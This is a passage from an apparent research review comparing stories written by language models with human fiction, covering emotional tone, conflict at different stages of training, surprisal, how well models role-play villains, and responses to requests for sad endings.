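| GPT-4o | 0.659 | 83% |

In human stories, friendly and hostile ties are about equally common, while in GPT-4o's stories friendly ties outnumber hostile ones by almost five to one. GPT-4o mini differs more from GPT-4o than from the human authors, so a single figure for "AI stories" would not show how much the models vary.

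The networks also differ in shape. Nonaka and Perry computed a clustering coefficient, which measures how often two of a character's contacts also have a tie to each other, averaged over all characters. For friendly ties, it is 0.53–0.59 in the models' stories and 0.26 in the human ones, while for hostile ties it is 0.07–0.21 in the models' stories and 0.40 in the human ones. Friends in the models' stories tend to form one close group, while hostility is more often between isolated pairs. Human stories have more groups of three or more characters who are all at odds.

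One of GPT-4o's stories follows the crew of a spaceship under Captain Elara Cassiopeia. Its fourth chapter is called "A Clash of Wills", but it opens with the crew working on a puzzle after allying with a mysterious stranger. Later chapters have a battle and a sacrifice. The story has plenty of danger, and a method that counts ties would still detect how much of it the crew face together.

The main weakness is that the method infers characters' relationships from the mood of a passage, so two friends under fire in a trench could get a hostile tie, and two rivals who exchange compliments at a banquet could get a friendly one. The sentiment classifier was 93% accurate on average across the 15 datasets used to train it, but Nonaka and Perry did not check its ties against human readers' judgements of these stories. The scores may therefore partly measure how pleasantly a model describes things.

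The instructions were also unusual, since each model first planned ten chapters and 19 characters, then wrote the chapters one by one at about 800 words each. A writer who has to give 19 characters something to do might well put most of them on the same side. The human authors had no such plan to follow, and many wrote for readers of an earlier era, because Project Gutenberg mostly holds books that are out of copyright. The finding is good evidence that these four models' science fiction has a friendlier tone, but weaker evidence that their characters have fewer enemies.

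The positive tone goes back at least to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. In *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024) compared 206,226 stories by gpt-3.5-turbo with 272,600 by Reddit users, written from about 97,000 shared prompts. They used word lists to score descriptions of the protagonist, which were either extracted from the story or inferred by a second program. The scores cover the whole story, so they do not show how it ends.

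GPT-3.5's protagonists were more positive and less intense than the human writers'. Its male protagonists, for instance, scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on valence and 0.54 lower on arousal. GPT-3.5's scores also varied less between stories, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 on both measures, compared with 1.0 and 1.1 for the human writers. The biggest gap was in dominance, which measures how much in control a character seems. GPT-3.5's male protagonists scored 0.92 standard deviations higher on it. Three years later, a quite different measure also shows AI protagonists in charge of events, since their own choices drive the resolution much more often than in human stories.

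Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was writing for Reddit and wanted other users to like and upvote its story. A writer with that goal might choose a more likeable hero. When they instead told the model that it was an award-winning author, they saw no obvious difference in style across 100 prompts, but they did not report emotion scores for that version. They also did not test whether their scores for whole stories match a reader's impression.

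### Premises, labels and human baselines

The large samples in these studies reduce the role of chance, but they do not correct for bias in the comparison. In *StoryScope*, the most likely source of bias is the premise. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each premise from the full text of a finished human story, so no human author worked from one. It was instructed to convey the story's theme and mood as well as a situation and a conflict.

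One premise is for a story about Dr. Temperance Brennan, a bioarchaeologist who helps the police with two burned bodies. The story must show how the case and the death of someone close to her permanently change the way she thinks about life and death. A model that follows this premise has to write a loss and an inner change, and the narrator would naturally comment on both. If many premises are like this, they could account for some of the gap in inner acceptance and in narrators who discuss the theme. Russell and colleagues released all the premises, so someone could remove those that mention an inner change and see how much of the gap remains.

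The same leak could hide a preference for happy endings. When a premise reveals that the hero dies or loses someone, a model has less room to write a happy ending. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a title, a genre and an opening situation, and 94% of its plots ended on a rise. *StoryScope* may be poorly suited to detecting this preference, which is another reason not to conclude much from the lack of a happiness feature.

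Length is a smaller concern. The human stories average about 6,400 words, but those by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi average around 3,000, and a shorter story has less room for a subplot. Russell and colleagues showed that the classifier does equally well on human and AI stories of matched length, so it isn't merely detecting short stories. They did not show how much the 79% for missing subplots would fall if every model wrote at full length. The gap would probably not disappear, because Claude and GPT-5.4 wrote slightly longer stories than the human authors, and a core feature has to separate all five models from the human authors.

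The labels come from Gemini 3 Flash, which is also one of the five writers. Russell and colleagues removed the writers' names. Gemini's answers were very consistent when it labelled the same stories five times. Two people answered 240 of the questions across 12 stories. Gemini's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91 and 0.77, compared with 0.74 between the two people. On these items, Gemini was about as reliable as a human reader.

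But 240 answers cover only 20 of the 304 features per story, and the reported agreement is an average across those features, so it doesn't show how well Gemini judges endings in particular. Accuracy can vary between features. Brei and colleagues' classifier, for example, was much better at telling whether a character changes than whether a character is closed. Gemini may also label its own endings as especially clear, which would make them look tidier than they are. Having another company's model label a sample of the endings would be a cheap way to test this.

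The list of features also depends on the procedure. In an early test, the researchers skipped the outlines and had the model compare the full stories. Only 6 of the 20 most telling features were the same, and many of the new ones concerned style. The core features could therefore leave out differences that are hard to see in an outline, such as a difference in suspense.

The human baselines have different weaknesses. Editors chose the anthology stories, perhaps partly because they were subtle or surprising, and the collection includes classics by Poe, Dickens and Wilde. Brei and colleagues' Reddit stories are recent and mostly by amateurs, with no editor to favour ambiguity. Models appear to write more settled stories than humans in both comparisons, so the taste of anthology editors probably isn't the whole explanation.

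The AI-written stories in these four studies all come from finished chat models, not base models, so the studies cannot show which stage of training caused the differences.

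## The same models before and after chat training

In their May 2026 study of Olmo, Li and colleagues cut each human-written story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. The base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of the 32-billion-parameter model each wrote five continuations from every cut. The researchers aimed to make the continuations as long as the missing text and compared each one with the author's own text.

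A classifier assigned each sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which were then grouped into families. The conflict family covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The surprise and curiosity family also includes confusion and realisation.

On a test set labelled by GPT-5.5, the classifier found only 52% of the conflict sentences, and a third of the sentences it labelled as conflict belonged in other categories. Li and colleagues argue that such errors can only shrink the gap between human and model text, because the same classifier labels both, but this holds only if it makes the same errors on both. They tested it on literary prose from other sources, not on Olmo's continuations, so its error rate on Olmo's writing is unknown. If Olmo's characters announce that they are furious while a *New Yorker* character shows it by silently folding a napkin, the classifier will miss more of the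 human conflict, and the real gap will be larger than the measured one.

### Conflict at each stage of training

These are the shares of sentences in each family for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Main emotion | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
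| Fear and nervousness | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Other | 7.3% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 8.0% | 7.5% |

The finished model (RLVR) writes well under half as many conflict sentences as the magazine's authors. The share of conflict sentences falls 39 percentage points from the base model, 36 of them during SFT. Most of the rise in neutral sentences also happens during SFT. Surprise and curiosity fall mainly during DPO, which roughly halves them.

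RLVR changes very little, although part of that stage rewarded ordinary chat answers. Its largest effect is two more points of neutral sentences.

The SFT step is harder to interpret because the prompt changed at the same time. As a control, Li and colleagues reran the base model with the instruction used for the later versions, to continue the story to its conclusion, placed before the story as plain text. On the *New Yorker* stories, the share of charged sentences (those labelled with conflict, surprise or curiosity) fell from 79.0% to 68.9%. After SFT it was 36.5%, so the instruction alone reproduced about a quarter of the drop. On the workshop and StoryStar stories, the instruction made almost no difference.

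This control is useful but incomplete, since a base model may ignore the request for a conclusion. The same request could have a larger effect on a model trained to follow instructions. Giving the SFT version only the opening, without the request, would test this.

### The base model as a reference point

In the *New Yorker* continuations, the share of sentences that express conflict falls from 46.7% in the base model to 7.7% after chat training. But the base model's share is more than twice that of human writers, and about two-thirds of the fall only removes this excess. The drop of five-sixths therefore overstates how much less conflict the chat-tuned model writes than humans do.

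Li and colleagues suggest that web text contains too much emotionally marked writing. The experiment may also have contributed. The base model's *New Yorker* continuations average 498 words but only 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 words for the human authors. The classifier gives each sentence a single label, and a longer sentence has more room for an angry phrase. The paper's statistical controls adjust for the number of sentences in a continuation, but not for sentence length.

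The sampling temperature was also high, at 1.2. A temperature above 1 makes a model pick less likely words more often than its own probabilities imply, which may have made the base model more erratic than it would be at an ordinary setting. Neither problem much affects the comparison between the human authors and the finished model, whose sentences average 15 words.

The excess of conflict appears only with *The New Yorker*. The shares of conflict sentences for the other two sources look quite different:

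| Source | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop stories | 11.2% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| StoryStar | 9.9% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

Here the base model's stories have about as much conflict as the human writers' stories, and the finished model's have about half as much. The base model's sentences are again around twice as long as the human writers', so the match could be partly a coincidence.

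The comparison between SFT and DPO is much cleaner, because both versions received the same instruction and, on these two sources, wrote sentences of nearly the same length. From SFT to DPO, conflict falls by 22% on the workshop stories and by 31% on StoryStar. This is the study's best evidence that a stage of chat training reduces expressed conflict. Preference tuning also matters more than the *New Yorker* figures suggest, since on StoryStar it accounts for more of the fall than SFT does.

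Li and colleagues emphasise that the gap between human and model is smaller for these stories than for professional fiction. This is true in percentage points, as the finished model's stories have 12 points less conflict than those by the *New Yorker* authors and about 5 points less than those by the other two groups. The difference is smaller in proportional terms, with the model's stories having 38% as much conflict as the *New Yorker* authors' and 53% as much as either of the other groups'.

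Other differences vanish. On StoryStar, 38.8% of the finished model's sentences are neutral, compared with 38.6% of those by amateur human writers. The model's characters still get angry less often.

The variation comes mostly from the human writing, where the share of charged sentences ranges from 23% to 41% across the three sources. In the finished model's continuations, it ranges only from 17% to 21%. Even when given most of a tense literary story, the model writes only slightly more charged prose than when given an amateur one.

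### Less anger without more warmth

The study shows muted conflict in Olmo's stories, but not greater happiness. On the *New Yorker* stories, the finished model's continuations contain slightly less warmth than the human authors' (5.6% against 6.4%) and slightly more sadness (10.9% against 8.6%). Warmth includes love, joy and gratitude. Both emotion families change only modestly after SFT.

It does not rule out happier endings either. The shares describe whole continuations, and a story can be sad for most of its length and still end happily. None of the measures records whether things end well for the main character or whether the plot is resolved.

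Fearful and nervous sentences make up 10.3% of the finished model's continuations, compared with 8.0% of the human text. A frightened character does not necessarily make the reader worry, but the higher share complicates the claim about suspense and makes it hard to describe the model's fiction as free of threat.

Comparing the four cuts roughly shows how stories wind down. When the SFT version writes the last 60% of a *New Yorker* story, 42.5% of its sentences are charged, almost the same as the human 42.0%. When it writes only the last tenth, its share drops to 29.2%, while the human share is still 39.5%. The SFT version's writing therefore seems to calm down towards the end much more than the human writing does. After DPO this drop disappears, because only 21–23% of the sentences are charged from any cut.

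Li and colleagues report these figures to check that their results hold at every cut, not as a finding about endings. The calmer final tenth fits the complaint about long, comfortable aftermaths, but a story can end calmly without resolving anything. For example, the farm story could end with the woman watching her brother drive away and going inside to wash the cups, with nothing settled between them.

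Their breakdown by cut does not separate warmth from sadness. Separating them for the last tenth would be an easy first test of whether chat training makes endings happier. A better test would be to have readers judge the arcs of complete stories from all four versions, as Tian and colleagues did with GPT-4's plots.

### How evenly the topic moves

The second measure is based on how a story moves from one subject to the next. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The distance between two neighbouring sentences is the size of the topic jump. Li and colleagues calculate the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the jump sizes divided by their average.

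Suppose a passage of the farm story has four jumps of 0.9, as the sister walks through the orchard, and then one of 1.4, when the scene cuts to the courtroom. The average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the coefficient is 0.2. If a writer adds a sentence or two about the drive to town, the jumps might become four of 0.95 and one of 1.2. The average is still 1.0, but the jumps are more even, so the coefficient falls to 0.1.

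For the *New Yorker* stories, the human average is 0.104. The base model is 8.0% below it, the SFT version 15.1%, and the DPO and RLVR versions both 22.2%. SFT and DPO therefore widen the gap equally, and RLVR does not widen it further. Adding the instruction to the base model's prompt did not lower the coefficient for any of the three sources, so the change of prompt probably does not explain the wider gap.

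The finished model's jumps vary less in size than the human ones, but not because it stays on one subject. Its average jump is slightly larger (1.167 against 1.133). Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each continuation 200 times and recalculated the coefficient. The original order gave a value 0.023 higher than the shuffled orders for the human stories, but only 0.005 higher for the finished model's stories. Most of the extra unevenness in human stories therefore depends on sentence order.

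One human story jumps from friends drinking and singing in a pub to election day in the next sentence, leaving the reader to fill in the time between. Given the same opening, the finished model stays with the friends as they plan a street dance with flashing lights.

But uneven jumps are not the same as suspense. In the human author's version of another story, the narrator is snorkelling and enjoys the waves until a bell calls her back to the boat for lunch. That passage scores 0.42. In the finished model's version, a shadow slides along the sand while the narrator freezes and tucks up her knees. That passage scores only 0.11, though many readers would find it more suspenseful, and Li and colleagues describe it as steadily escalating suspense. They chose these examples to illustrate the measure, so the examples do not show how often a more suspenseful passage scores lower.

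### Is chat training just editing?

Li and colleagues give two replies to an objection they raise themselves. Editors also cut melodrama, smooth out erratic passages and keep a style consistent, and perhaps chat training does the same to a base model that overdoes everything.

The finished model overshoots the human level, writing stories that are more muted than those of human writers. The overshoot is clear for conflict, for surprise and curiosity, and for neutral sentences. Whether the finished model is also farther from human writers than the base model was depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or ratios. In percentage points, it is farther away only on neutral sentences, which go from 15.5 points below the human level to 16.4 above, while conflict goes from 26.7 points above to 12.3 below. In ratios, neutral sentences move closer to the human level and conflict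 moves farther away: the base model has 2.3 times the human share of conflict, and human writers have 2.6 times the finished model's share.

Their second reply, which is stronger, is that the finished model's stories least resemble those in *The New Yorker*, which are professionally edited. The magazine's stories contain twice as much conflict as the unedited stories on StoryStar. Editors also choose which stories to print, so this does not prove that editing adds conflict, but it does show that stories can keep their conflict through a demanding editorial process. If chat training is a kind of editing, its standards differ from the magazine's.

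### Other model families

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the base and chat versions of three other models. They report only the combined share of charged sentences for these models, not the share for conflict alone. The human figures for *The New Yorker* vary because the sets of matched stories differ.

| Model | Source | Human | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | *The New Yorker* | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% |
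| | Workshop | 25.4% | 43.8% | 29.1% |
| | StoryStar | 22.6% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *The New Yorker* | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% |
| | Workshop | 25.4% | 58.4% | 55.9% |
| | StoryStar | 22.6% | 57.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | *The New Yorker* | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% |
| | Workshop | 25.4% | 48.0% | 27.9% |
| | StoryStar | 22.6% | 46.9% | 24.9% |

The chat version has fewer charged sentences than the base version in all nine comparisons, so the decrease is not unique to Olmo. Its size varies widely. On StoryStar, Gemma's share of charged sentences drops by 22 points, while Llama's drops by less than 2.

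On *The New Yorker*, all three chat models end up within about two points of the human writers, whereas Olmo ends up 20 points below them. On the other two sources, all three still have more charged sentences than the human writers, and Llama's chat version has more than twice as many. These models' stories could still have less conflict than people's if surprise and curiosity make up the difference, but the combined figures cannot show whether they do.

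The fall from base to chat therefore looks fairly general, but on this measure the shortfall against human fiction is shown only for Olmo. The base versions again received no instruction, and with only two versions of each model, we can't tell which stage of training caused the fall.

### How sure a model is of its next sentence

Suspense requires uncertainty, so a model's stories may lose suspense if chat training makes them more predictable. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, tested 28 models from the Olmo, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, most of them in matching base and chat versions. Every model received only the story so far, with no instruction, which avoids the difference in prompts that complicates the Olmo comparison.

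The experiment moves through a human story one sentence at a time. At each point the model writes its own next sentence, with exactly as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the author's. Sui then calculates the average surprisal per token for both sentences. A token to which the model assigns probability p has a surprisal of −log p, so a probability of one in two gives 0.69 and one in twenty gives 3.0.

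Sui compared 11 pairs of base and chat models on two collections of stories. The human sentence was 2.1 to 2.3 times as surprising to base models as their own. For chat versions, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 3.9, and the gap widened significantly in 18 of the 22 comparisons. On *New Yorker* stories, the ratio rose from 2.15 to 2.99 for Olmo 3 32B and from 2.21 to 3.90 for Gemma 3 4B, but it barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B.

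These ratios greatly exaggerate the difference between human and model writing. A model generates sentences from words it assigns high probability, so its own sentences necessarily score as less surprising. When Sui used Llama 3.1 8B to score sentences by four other chat models, the human sentences were only 1.02 to 1.16 times as surprising as the models' sentences.

For this reason Sui relies more on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the story so far helps to predict the next sentence. For each token, it is

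log P(token | story so far, sentence so far) − log P(token | sentence so far),

averaged over the sentence. A stock phrase that would be likely in any story scores low, because the earlier text adds little. A sentence that follows closely from what has already happened scores high.

This difference remains when Llama scores the *New Yorker* sentences. The human median is 1.31, and the four chat models range from 1.73 to 1.93. These values are logarithms, and they mean that knowing the story so far makes each token about 3.7 times as probable in a typical human sentence and 5.6 to 6.9 times as probable in a model's. The chat models stay closer to what the earlier text suggests. In a separate test of eight chat models, each scoring its own text, the gap was wider for stories than for essays or news.

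But Llama did not score any base models, so this result cannot show what chat training changed. When the models score themselves, the PMI gap widens significantly in 14 of the 22 comparisons. The gap does not change significantly for Olmo 3 32B on the *New Yorker* stories, and it shrinks for Qwen3 4B. The evidence that chat training ties sentences more closely to the preceding story is therefore mixed.

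The evidence is firmer that chat training makes most models assign higher probability to their own next words. The surprisal of a model's own sentences fell in 9 of the 11 pairs. For Olmo 3 32B on *New Yorker* stories, it dropped from 1.09 to 0.88, equivalent to choosing among 2.4 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 3.0. Surprisal rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B.

None of this measures suspense directly, and Sui says that token scores cannot capture how a plot releases information. In the courtroom version of the farm story, the mother's reply overturns the case in very ordinary words. A language model would assign a much lower probability to an odd metaphor about the judge's hat, even though the metaphor would not affect the plot.

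More surprise would not necessarily make the stories better. Scores from an automatic judge of writing quality were only weakly related to surprisal, with average rank correlations of 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text.

The Olmo experiment suggests that preference tuning is one source of the narrowing. Li and colleagues compared the five continuations that each version wrote from the same opening. After SFT, the variance in their style was 0.83 times the base model's, and after preference tuning with DPO it was 0.37 times. The prompt was the same at both stages and the continuations were of similar length, so neither prompt nor length explains the drop from SFT to DPO.

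West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar narrowing outside fiction. They compared base models with models that have had training such as RLHF, which they call aligned, on tasks that reward unpredictability. When asked for random numbers, the aligned models favoured 7. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, the aligned models became almost fully predictable in some situations. Base models did consistently better on these tasks, and models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse.

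In their creative writing task, West and Potts found that aligned models favored pleasant writing over originality. This result is the closest of the three studies' findings to the complaint about happy endings, but writing can be pleasant even when its subject is unhappy, as in a good elegy.

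## Villains and immoral characters in role-play tests

A story with serious conflict usually needs someone who is willing to lie, steal or hurt people. If chat-tuned models portray such characters unconvincingly, that could partly explain why their stories have little conflict. Role-play tests check this by giving a model a character and judging how well it plays the part.

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) presented Moral RolePlay, a test with 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. Paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, are selfless. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but may use questionable methods. Egoists put themselves first and manipulate others without necessarily wishing them harm. Villains, such as the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon, try to hurt people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the levels and labelled each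 character with traits from a fixed list.

The prompt instructs the model to act as an expert actor and stay in the character's persona and tone. It then gives a character profile and a scene description, and the model responds as the character. Presenting the task as acting should make a model less likely to refuse on moral grounds.

Another language model compares the performance with the profile and gives each lapse a penalty from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The fidelity score is

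S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dm + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the penalties, Dm is the largest single penalty, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. The last term makes up for the extra chances to slip in a longer part.

In one scene, Maeve, a deceitful fairy queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. The Chinese model GLM-4.6 received one penalty when playing Maeve, a 4 for a reckless provocation. If she spoke six times, the model's score would be 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5. Claude Opus 4.1 received two penalties, a 5 for having Maeve give away the location of a key too easily and a 3 for having her snarl with rage. With six turns, its score would be 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4.

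### Why the score drops at the egoists

| | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fidelity score | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Negative traits per character | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Labelled manipulative (of 200) | 0 | 6 | 135 | 154 |
| Labelled cruel (of 200) | 0 | 0 | 41 | 181 |
| Share of the source data | 23.6% | 46.3% | 27.5% | 2.6% |

Villains score 0.59 points lower than paragons. If their parts are equally long, that gap is about one extra penalty point per character, or one minor lapse. Shorter parts could also explain it, since a villain with four fewer turns than a paragon would score 0.6 points lower for the same mistakes. Yi and colleagues do not report the number of turns at each moral level.

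Nearly three-quarters of the decline comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, where the score falls by 0.43. It falls by only 0.09 between the egoists and the villains. The number of negative traits does not explain this difference, since it rises by about two in both cases.

The kind of trait is a better explanation. Manipulation is rare among the flawed-but-good characters and common among the egoists, while villains differ from egoists mostly in their cruelty. Cruelty is probably easier to act than manipulation. Joffrey can just threaten the crowd, but a manipulator has to want one thing and say another for a whole scene. A model that is bad at manipulation will already do badly with egoists, so its score drops only a little further with villains.

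Yi and colleagues say that models often replace manipulation with open aggression, and they illustrate this with one scene, between Maeve and Erawan. In the novel, Maeve takes the shapes of other women to seduce Erawan, and he refuses because she is his brother's wife. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she insults him and he threatens to send her back in pieces. Yi and colleagues do not count how often models make this kind of change.

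The shouting match is less faithful to the characters than GLM-4.6's version but has more open conflict, so a low fidelity score doesn't show that a scene lacks conflict. Claude's four lapses may reduce suspense more than conflict, because in two of them Claude reveals information that a schemer would withhold.

The penalties for single traits are less informative than they look. Hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) villains have some of the highest average penalties, which Yi and colleagues attribute to a conflict with training for honesty and helpfulness. But loyal villains average 3.74, although no safety training discourages loyalty, and even loyal paragons (3.43) do worse than cruel villains (3.33). Villains with nearly the same traits can also have very different penalties. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both malicious, cruel, selfish and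 manipulative, yet Kate's average penalty is 3.70 and Lilith's is 1.89.

Villain scores also vary widely between models, from 2.33 for Qwen3-Max to 2.96 for GLM-4.6. This gap is wider than the one between the average scores for paragons and villains. GLM-4.6 even plays villains more faithfully than Qwen3-Max with reasoning plays paragons (a score of 2.83). A model's popularity as a chatbot is a poor predictor of its villain score. GLM-4.6 ranked first for villains but tenth in Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place in Arena and ranked fourteenth for villains.

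Letting a model reason before it answers does not make it better at playing villains on average. Across seven models that can work with or without reasoning, the average villain score was 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 2.71 to 2.82, while GLM-4.5 fell from 2.69 to 2.55. Telling the model "you are playing" the character instead of "you are" the character also made almost no difference.

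### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. Their experiment cannot test this directly because it includes no base models. They point out that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, rank between tenth and sixteenth out of 18 on villains. But a low rank could reflect weaker role-play in general. The Claude models' scores fall by an average of 0.72 from paragons to villains, compared with 0.62 for the five other models tested both with and without reasoning. This small difference is weak evidence that safety training especially harms Claude's portrayal of villains.

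Rarity could also help explain the small drop in score from egoists to villains, but it does not fit the larger drop to egoists. Villains make up only 2.6% of the portrayals in the source data, and if fiction in general is similar, models have had few of them to learn from. Egoists, however, score half a point lower than paragons even though they are more common in the same data.

The difficulty of the role is harder to rule out as an explanation for poor portrayals of villains. To play a liar, a model has to keep track of what is true, what the character has claimed and what the other characters believe, which would be difficult even without safety training.

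Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles for 211 characters, 109 from well-known films and series and 102 invented for the study. About half were moral and half immoral. Each scene had three characters and lasted 18 turns. GPT-4o judged how human the characters seemed, how closely they followed their profiles and how good the storyline was.

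All five models did worse when at least two of the three characters were immoral. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, scored 44.8 on moral scenes and 35.6 on immoral ones. The models scored about the same on well-known and invented characters, and the only significant difference favoured the invented ones. So a model can play a character well without having read about them, although immoral characters of any kind could still be rarer in its training text.

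Jun and colleagues also compared three training stages of Olmo 3.1 32B:

| | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to profile, moral scenes | 15.9 | 16.7 | 15.2 |
| Fidelity to profile, immoral scenes | 13.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Overall gap between moral and immoral scenes | 4.5 | 7.6 | 6.5 |

Preference tuning with DPO nearly halved the model's fidelity to immoral characters and slightly raised its fidelity to moral ones. This is the best evidence that chat training makes villains less convincing. Li and colleagues found that expressed conflict fell at the same stage in a closely related Olmo model. But more than half of the overall gap between moral and immoral characters existed after SFT, and without a base model for comparison, it is unclear how much of that comes from SFT and how much from the difficulty of the roles.

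Preference tuning also covers more than safety. Olmo 3 learned partly from comparisons between a large model's answers and a very small model's. If Olmo 3.1 did too, its villains may have become milder because it learned the large model's general style, without being taught anything about harm.

Part of the skill seems to survive the training. Jun and colleagues ran a model twice for each word, once with the full profile and once with the immoral parts removed. They then calculated

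z = z_full + α(z_full − z_clean),

where z_full and z_clean are the scores that the two runs give to each possible next word, and α, set to 1, controls the strength of the effect. This favours words that the immoral parts of the profile make more likely. Fidelity in immoral scenes rose from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small. Neither model received any new training, so they could evidently do better than their defaults.

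The same result makes it less likely that GPT-4o, the judge, was biased toward pleasant characters, because that bias should have lowered the scores for these performances. A small check with human raters also suggests the judge was not biased in this way, since they gave Mistral Small's moral scenes 3.63 on a five-point scale and its immoral ones 3.39.

Jun and colleagues rely more on an experiment in which they rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones. Qwen3-235B's score dropped from 38.1 to 15.9. But characters who were immoral from the start had scored 29.7, so the rewriting must have done more than make the characters as immoral as those. It may have made them more extreme or less coherent. Changing only a character's goal is a cleaner test, and it lowered the score to 26.0.

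### Playing a villain and inventing one

All these tests assign the model an immoral character, whereas a request for a story often specifies no villain and leaves the model to choose whether to include one. For example, a model playing the brother in the farm story, with a profile that calls him deceitful and remorseless, fails if he confesses at the first question. A model asked only for a story about a family selling its farm may never invent a forger. A model could be bad at one of these tasks and good at the other, so Moral RolePlay cannot show that chat models leave villains out of their stories.

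Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026), in *Breaking the Assistant Mold*, come closer to testing which characters a model invents. They had GPT-4o create 100 characters for each of ten settings, then repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3. The settings were based on films and series that the descriptions did not name. One, based on *Game of Thrones*, was a walled medieval port of nobles, soldiers and commoners, and the model had to populate it without being told to include a character like Joffrey.

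The casts came from two existing methods. One prompts the model for a number of characters, and the other adapts personas from a large collection. The model then played each character and said whether it agreed with ten everyday moral statements, such as that lying is bad and that people should not steal. With both methods, the characters overwhelmingly agreed. They also nearly always gave direct answers to small-talk questions, such as what they did for fun, whereas some real people would refuse or change the subject.

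The moral statements are a weak test of villainy. Most people agree that stealing is wrong, including many thieves, and a hypocrite would say so too. Joffrey might well endorse one of the ten statements, that it is important to be a team player in team sports. Qraitem and colleagues did not put the statements to characters invented by human writers, so the study does not show how much disagreement to expect.

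The test also measures invention and performance together. A character might agree that lying is bad because the model invented a decent person, or because it invented a crook and then answered politely for him. As a remedy, the researchers added one of eight moral positions to each profile, ranging from protecting the vulnerable to cheating and betraying others for gain. The answers became much more varied, so the models could express bad morals when the profile specified them. This suggests the casts were uniform largely because the models had not invented characters with bad morals. It does not contradict the low scores for manipulators, because disagreeing with a statement is much easier than deceiving someone for a whole scene.

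None of these studies counts antagonists or harmful acts in stories that models wrote freely. Brei and colleagues labelled only protagonists, and Russell and colleagues' finding about morally mixed choices is also limited to them. In Rettberg and Wigers' stories, gpt-4o-mini sometimes invents opponents without being asked to.

Nonaka and Perry have data that could support a rough count of villains. They gave each character a score meant to show how heroic or villainous the character is, based on the character's ties and the ties of the character's contacts. They report only whether characters with similar scores tend to appear together, and on that measure GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not differ significantly from the human writers. A count of characters with strongly villainous scores would be more useful here, although those scores would still depend on the mood of the passages in which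 the characters appear.

A more direct method would use the folklorist Vladimir Propp's list of 31 plot functions. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of Chinese fiction written by language models, draws on this list. One function, villainy, covers any act in which the villain causes harm or injury, and another covers the repair of that harm. Coders could mark both functions in stories by human writers, base models and chat models, all written from prompts that mention no villain. This would show how often each group's stories introduce a harmful act and how often the harm is later put right.

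## What models do when asked for sad, dark or unresolved endings

A model that nearly always writes happy endings may be unable to write any other kind, or may write others only when asked. GPT-4 ended 94% of its film plots on a rise without being asked for a particular ending, so that result describes its default. To show that a model can't write unhappy endings, researchers would have to ask it for one and see it fail.

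### Four responses to one request

Suppose a user asks for a sad version of the farm story. The model could respond in four ways:

- It refuses to write the story.
- It ignores the word "sad", and the family plants the pear tree as usual.
- It softens the ending. The family loses the farm and the mother dies, but the brother and sister make up at the funeral and agree that love matters more than land.
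- It complies fully. The mother tells the judge that the signature is hers, and the sister drives home alone.

Softening is the easiest response to miscount, because coders will count the same story as compliant if they check whether anything terrible happens, but as a happy ending if they check the mood of the last paragraph. A model can also soften an unresolved ending, for example by leaving a court case undecided but having a character reflect that some questions have no answers.

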